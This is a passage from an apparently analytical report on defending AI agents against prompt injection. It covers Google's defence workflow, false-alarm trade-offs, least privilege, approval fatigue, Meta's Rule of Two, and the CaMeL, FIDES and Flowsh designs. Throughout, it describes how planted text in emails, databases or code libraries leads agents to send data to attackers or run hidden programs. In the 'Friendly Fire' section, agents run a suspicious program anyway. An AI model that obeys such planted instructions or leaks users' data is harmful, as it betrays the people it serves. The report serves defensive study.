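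Google looks for new attacks in four ways: its specialists attack its products, automated programs generate and refine attacks, outside researchers report weaknesses for rewards, and staff follow what others publish. Google then reproduces each new attack, checks that it isn't a duplicate, records what harm it could do and assigns someone to deal with it.

The quickest response to an attack is usually to change a fixed rule. Google can require the user to confirm an action, remove suspicious web addresses or forbid certain combinations of tools. A central system applies these rules, so staff can block a particular attack by changing a setting, without waiting for a model to be retrained. A narrow rule may not stop a reworded version of the attack, so it is mainly a temporary measure.

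Google then uses a system called Simula to generate variations on the attack. It trains its filters on some of them and keeps others back to test whether the retrained filters recognise examples they were not trained on. Gavish reports that the new workflow increased production of this artificial data by 75%. Google also uses language models as filters, and improves them by rewriting their instructions and measuring the effect. It trains Gemini, too, to ignore harmful instructions in the material it reads.

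Google tests whether a new defence helps by simulating attacks on programs such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and with it off. This comparison is sensible because Google could otherwise credit a new filter with blocking attacks that the model would have ignored anyway.

The examples Google keeps back are still variations on attacks it knows about, so a filter that recognises all of them might miss an attack based on a new idea, as Microsoft's filter missed the EchoLeak email. Google tries to reduce this risk by continually searching for new attacks, and Gavish accepts that a company can't solve prompt injection once and then forget about it.

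Gavish writes that training reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at ordinary work. He gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is. He also doesn't say how often the defences block harmless material.

### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm occurs when a filter blocks something harmless. A filter could stop every emailed attack by blocking all email, so a low attack success rate is impressive only if the agent can still do its job.

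False alarms are hard to avoid because attacks are rare compared with ordinary text. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one web page in 124,000. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages, an agent reading pages at random would get about 1,240 false alarms for every page with a planted instruction. Most of the planted instructions would be harmless too. Users who see that many warnings will soon stop reading them.

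Many ordinary emails also look like attacks. The accountant's request for the March invoices is an instruction from outside the conversation that concerns private data and mentions a deadline. A filter strict enough to stop every forged request like this would probably stop some genuine ones. Similarly, safety instructions in the tests by He and colleagues made GPT-5.4 harder to scam but also led it to refuse more legitimate requests.

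The right balance between false alarms and missed attacks depends on the job. A false alarm that delays a holiday booking by a minute does little harm compared with a leaked passport number. In a hospital, an agent that ignores a genuine message about a patient could do more harm than one that occasionally trusts an advertisement too readily. Anthropic makes a similar choice with Fable 5.1's filters against hacking, accepting that they will block some harmless work because it wants a wider margin of safety while it improves them.

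### Whether a low rate is low enough

ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that a well-trained model, probes and auto mode together reduce the attack success rate in Claude Code to "~0". On this optimistic view, the remaining risk is small enough for people to use agents for a good deal of real work, much as they use email despite fraud.

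Willison considers even a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs to steal the data only once. Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying in August 2025 that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

The rates have fallen a long way since then, but that does not refute Schneier. By "secure" he seems to mean that an attacker can't get in, and a success rate of 0.1% shows that some attackers can. Cherny's "~0" describes test results, and attackers will try things the testers did not. The progress is still valuable, because an attacker would need to work considerably harder for the same result. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate over 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 6.5% to 1.0%.

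Willison's argument is strongest when an attacker has a valuable target, can try repeatedly and gets some indication of what went wrong. It is weaker for people nobody has a special reason to attack. If the shopkeeper's agent receives ten hostile emails a year and gives in to 0.1% of them, the chance of a successful attack in any year is about 1%. A bank whose agent receives 10,000 a year and gives in at the same rate would almost certainly suffer at least one successful attack, assuming the attempts are independent. The shopkeeper and the bank could therefore reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same model with the same filters.

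Nobody knows how many hostile emails a typical agent receives, so the shopkeeper can't do this calculation with confidence. The number could also rise quickly if agents become common enough to attract more criminals. A sevenfold increase in attempts would cancel out the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

The damage a successful attack would do matters as much as its probability. A 1% chance of losing files that the shopkeeper can restore from a backup may be acceptable, but the same chance of publishing every customer's bank details probably isn't. An owner can choose a resistant model and switch on its filters, but has much more control over what the agent can reach if an attack gets through.

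## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

If a forged email fools the shopkeeper's agent despite its training and filters, the harm depends on what the agent can reach and what it can do there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, calls the harm that remains possible when all the controls are working the "effective blast radius". An owner can shrink this radius without predicting what an attacker will write.

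### Restricting the agent's access

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. An agent that summarises email needs to read it but not to send or delete it. Removing those two abilities limits data theft and deletion, but someone has to work out what each task requires. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent can't finish the task, and OpenAI warns that people may then turn to tools with less oversight.

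Permissions also can't cover everything an owner intends. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent may have permission to pay that supplier that amount, but nobody has authorised it to renew a contract. Steps like this should require separate approval.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine that holds copies of the files the job needs. If a manipulated agent deletes everything in it, the owner loses only the copies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that sandboxes take work to maintain because each new ability needs configuring. They can also have bugs, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that some in Claude Code's sandbox let code escape in 2026. Even a sandbox without bugs doesn't stop an agent from misusing abilities the owner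 has left on. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email can still put private data into a plausible message, as Tallam and Miller (2025) explain in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. The thief at Cline used a key that still worked six days after the company said it had revoked everything. Even a one-day lifetime may be too long, since attackers in the Dragos study tested some stolen keys within hours. Short-lived keys require a service to issue them, and a long job can fail when its key expires. Short-lived keys also don't stop a manipulated agent from doing harm while its key is valid. OpenAI says that cancelling a key doesn't stop work already under way, and that stopping the agent may leave working keys with other services, so responders have to cancel the keys and stop the agent.

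### Checking identities and destinations

An agent that recognises its owner by account number is harder to fool than one that goes by display name. The check is more reliable if the program around the model compares the account numbers and refuses sensitive tool calls requested from any other account, because an attacker can't then bypass it by persuading the model. This would have stopped the stranger who used the name of Ash's owner in a private channel. It would not stop someone who had stolen the owner's account, and an owner who loses access to their account would need another way to prove who they are.

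A list of approved destinations limits where an agent can send data. Willison (2023) recommended such a list for links and images in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, two years before EchoLeak leaked data through an image. He specified that the approved sites must not let an attacker collect the data. Microsoft's list, which included the Teams service, did not meet this condition.

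*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a fixed check for Google's Chrome browser, which now includes an agent. The check lets the model open only addresses that are already publicly known, so it would block an address newly made up to carry a customer's name. But ZombieAgent leaked data by choosing among complete addresses prepared in advance, so an attacker who first made such addresses public might get past the check. Restricting destinations also hinders an agent whose job is to write to new customers or explore unfamiliar websites.

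### Making deletion reversible

An agent that tidies files can be restricted to moving them to a trash folder that it cannot empty. A delay before permanent deletion, like the 48 hours that Railway now applies to every method of deletion, gives the owner time to notice. Overwriting needs separate protection, since the files that Gemini CLI replaced never passed through the trash. A system that keeps earlier versions of each file would have saved them.

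Backups help only if the agent's credentials don't give it access to them. At PocketOS, the recent backups seemed to vanish along with the database. Keeping copies also takes up storage and can conflict with privacy, because a customer who asks a shop to erase an address does not want it to stay in a backup for years.

### Human confirmation and approval fatigue

An agent's owner can require a person to confirm irreversible actions before the agent takes them. Chrome's agent, for example, is supposed to pause before it completes a purchase or sends a message. Confirmation takes time and works only if the person reads the request. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible, a problem now known as approval fatigue.

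Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A research firm tested this more directly by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

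Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check on tool calls, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or just under 90%. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code, but they would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode. Since auto mode missed about one command in nine, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

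Asking for approval less often may help. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people can also read one plan more carefully than a hundred commands. The wording of a request matters too. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, what it touches and where any data will go. The shopkeeper can check a request to send eleven invoices to a new address more easily than a request to use the mail tool.

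### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out when an agent needs this kind of supervision. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- B: it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it "can change state or communicate externally"

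Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties within one session, without starting a fresh context window, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the owner must have another reliable way to check them.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that reads new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. This assistant has all three properties, so its owner has to restrict one of them.

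| Properties kept in full | What the assistant can do alone | What must go or needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read any email and search the private mailbox | Sending needs approval, except to trusted recipients |
| B and C | Search the private mailbox and send replies | Email from anyone but trustworthy senders must go |
| A and C | Read email from strangers and send replies | Access to the private mailbox and other sensitive data must go |

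For the shopkeeper, the first option is probably best. The second would make the agent ignore most customers, and an attacker could still get in by taking over a trusted sender's account. The third might suit a separate address for public enquiries, where the agent can access only the opening hours and prices.

Meta's example is about stolen data, so its first option mentions approval only for sending. But deleting an email also changes state, so under the rule's wording it would need approval too. The rule also applies to one session at a time, and ZombieAgent showed that a stranger's instruction can stay in memory until a later session. An owner who follows the rule should therefore treat any saved note that might contain an outsider's text as untrustworthy input.

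Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or milder results of prompt injection, such as a false answer. The rule also works poorly for agents that run in the background, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

### Separating reading from acting

Most owners want an email assistant because it combines all three properties. The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as they depend on current language models, and recommends limiting what an agent can do. One way is to have strangers' text read by a separate part of the agent that can't act, and to keep that text away from the part that can.

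In April 2023, Willison proposed a design that uses two models. A privileged model takes the user's orders and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them.

If the shopkeeper asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a label such as "variable 1". The privileged model then requests a summary of variable 1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as variable 2. Without ever seeing the text of the email, the privileged model instructs the controller to show variable 2 to the shopkeeper. If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, it reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

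Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake can let untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the shopkeeper, for example by asking them to paste private data into a website.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes another gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that year. Suppose the shopkeeper asks the agent to send the March invoices to the address in the accountant's latest email. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. A forged email can trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the invoices there.

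Google DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses this by controlling the data as well as the plan. The privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and gives each value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted value counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the owner's policies. In the shopkeeper's case, the tags would show that the address came from an email, and the interpreter could ask for approval unless the address was on a trusted list.

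Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy also relied on capabilities. In both designs, ordinary software keeps the record of authority because the component doing the work can't be trusted to keep it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's central guarantee is that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. An email can still influence which planned branch the program takes. If the plan is to send a refund when the customer reports damage, a false report will trigger the refund.

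How well the data is protected depends on the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes new runs of CaMeL in which, with policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and policies that often require approval bring back approval fatigue.

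CaMeL can't help much when the user tells the agent to obey a document. In two of the runs without policy checks, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could turn the file's instructions into tool calls, which let whoever wrote the file control the agent.

The design also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller object that an attacker could trick a user into pasting a harmful request. They add that secrets can leak through indirect signals, such as how many times a program repeats a step, without breaking any policy about the data itself.

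Another gap appears when agents give work to other agents, because CaMeL's guarantee can hold for each agent without holding for the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent fetched the records, and the second put a summary of them into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it made the planted instruction part of its plan and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

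The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter stops anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel. Across five models, each attacked 949 times, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

### What CaMeL costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do things like handle email and make bank payments. In *SecureClaw* (2026), however, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, finished 59 but let a few attacks through.

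Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL with unprotected agents on 112 professional tasks that required several agents. Averaged over five models, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL increased it by less than one point. The researchers did not switch on any data policies, which would probably have increased the loss. Some loss is inherent in the design, because an agent that plans everything in advance can't change course when it finds something unexpected.

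*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

CaMeL may still be worthwhile for the newest models, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how cleverly the planted text is written. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, and only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5. But these tests used a benchmark's existing attacks, and an attacker who adapts might do much better.

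### Successors and use in products

Some of CaMeL's successors keep the data tags but let the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, laid the basis for FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels all the text an agent reads by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent answering mail for a user called Alex. One email, from Priya, contains sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Only people entitled to read both emails may see a reply based on both:

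{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. This prevents accidental leaks as well as deliberate theft, because the check applies whatever the reason for sending.

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support for FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists some weaknesses. If a developer forgets to label a source, the system treats its contents as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption. Once the agent has read one untrusted message, the rest of the session normally counts as untrusted, which can block harmless work.

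*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of labelling to the command line, where nobody can reliably predict everything a command will do. It lets the command run but keeps its file changes in a separate layer. If the changes break a policy, the user can reject them before they affect the real files. Flowsh checks web requests before they are sent, because they can't be undone.

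Flowsh reduced approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office work and 22.5 on a command-line benchmark, compared with a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. But it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. In a separate test without approvals, no attack succeeded, even when Kim and colleagues assumed the attacker fully controlled the model's output. Flowsh may be the most promising of the successors for an owner worried about both deleted files and approval fatigue.

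Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner can't predict what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a design in which the privileged model writes a plan with branches for different situations, while a quarantined model processes the screenshots.

Chrome uses a looser version of the idea. Parker describes a second model, partly inspired by CaMeL and Willison's design, that can veto the agent's actions if they don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. The veto still depends on a model's judgement, so it is a useful extra check but lacks CaMeL's guarantee. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may act on during a task, and a fuller design would limit which sites it can read.

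### Five cases replayed

The table applies these measures to five of the earlier cases. Its judgements are this report's analysis, not the investigators' findings, although Cline and AWS both blamed excessive permissions.

| Case | What would probably have stopped it | What would have reduced the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | A bug-sorting agent that could not run commands, or storage separate from the release process | Publishing credentials that expired quickly |
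| EchoLeak | Approved destinations that could not pass data on | Keeping outside email away from searches of company files |
| Amazon Q | A build token that could not change the code | An isolated machine without cloud credentials, and separate backups |
| Comet | Confirmation showing which files would go and who had asked | Trash the agent could not empty, and backups |
| Email disclosure by Ash | A mail tool that gave each verified person only their own correspondence | The owner's approval before sharing anyone else's email |

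The Cline case shows why isolation must include the storage an agent shares with other programs. In Microsoft's FIDES example, an agent that sorts bug reports is not allowed to write files while an untrusted report is in its context window. A similar rule against running commands would probably have protected Cline.

Human confirmation would have done little to stop EchoLeak, because the user only asked a question and received an answer. Treating images from unapproved sites as public, as Microsoft suggests, would not have been enough either, because the data left through an approved site.

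For Amazon Q, the best remedy is a token with narrower permissions, because it would have kept the hacker's code out of the release. Separating trusted from untrusted text wouldn't have helped, because the planted code's instructions reached the agent the same way a user's would.

Comet is a hard case for CaMeL because the user had asked the agent to complete tasks found in email. A policy on deletion could still have required the user's confirmation, but this would have helped only if the user noticed that a stranger had set the task.

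Ash's disclosure needed no hidden instructions, and the researcher had a genuine reason to ask for his own messages. A mail tool with the suggested limit would have given him only those messages, whatever Ash did to try to make amends. It would also have stopped Jarvis from sending its owner's bank details to a stranger.

### The "Friendly Fire" brief

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, doubts that such limits are enough. In July 2026, its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf published a demonstration called "Friendly Fire". They planted text in an open-source library, then asked coding agents to check the library for security problems. The text got the agents to run a hidden program on the user's own computer.

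The same attack worked unchanged on Claude Code with three Claude models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. According to The Hacker News, the newer models sometimes detected that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. The agents had no sandbox and were in modes that approve most commands automatically. Users had to switch these modes on at the time, but Anthropic made its version the default for many Claude Code users the following month. No criminal use of the method had been reported. Neither company had responded to ITPro's request for comment when it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

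In a test Anthropic commissioned that July, however, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, including Sonnet 5, which AI Now had manipulated in the same mode. Both results can be true because the commissioned test covered 72 fixed scenarios, whereas Milanov and Khlaaf designed a different attack specifically for code review.

The AI Now Institute advises against using any agent that takes in untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including the computer it runs on. Its advice also covers agents whose output feeds into security decisions or goes unchecked into an automated process. Taken literally, this rules out most coding agents and many email assistants.

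The institute does not accept human oversight as a solution, because people under time pressure trust the machine too readily and tire of approving its requests. Anthropic's experiment strongly supports this point, though Anthropic responded by automating the checks. The institute thinks that limiting an agent's autonomy may reduce the risk, but that organisations will struggle to remove it completely.

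Others think that limiting an agent's access can make such work acceptable. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that no model update will fix the weakness. But he blames a set-up in which one process, protected only by a classifier, handles untrusted data, can run commands and has access to sensitive systems. He argues for separating those powers and controlling what the agent does as it runs.

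OpenAI makes a similar argument using the example of an agent that fixes a bug in a company's code. An attacker plants instructions for it to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. Rules outside the model block those changes, and the agent can propose a fix but not add it to the finished product. A deceived agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but these limits keep the harm from reaching customers.

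Isolating the agent is enough protection for many uses. If an agent reviews unfamiliar code on a disposable machine, with no passwords and no way to contact the outside world, an attacker who takes control of it gains very little. That may not be enough for a power grid, where a single escape from the sandbox could be disastrous. A sandbox also can't stop a deceived agent from reporting that malicious code is safe. If the company then installs that code on its main systems, the attacker can do harm there without controlling the agent.
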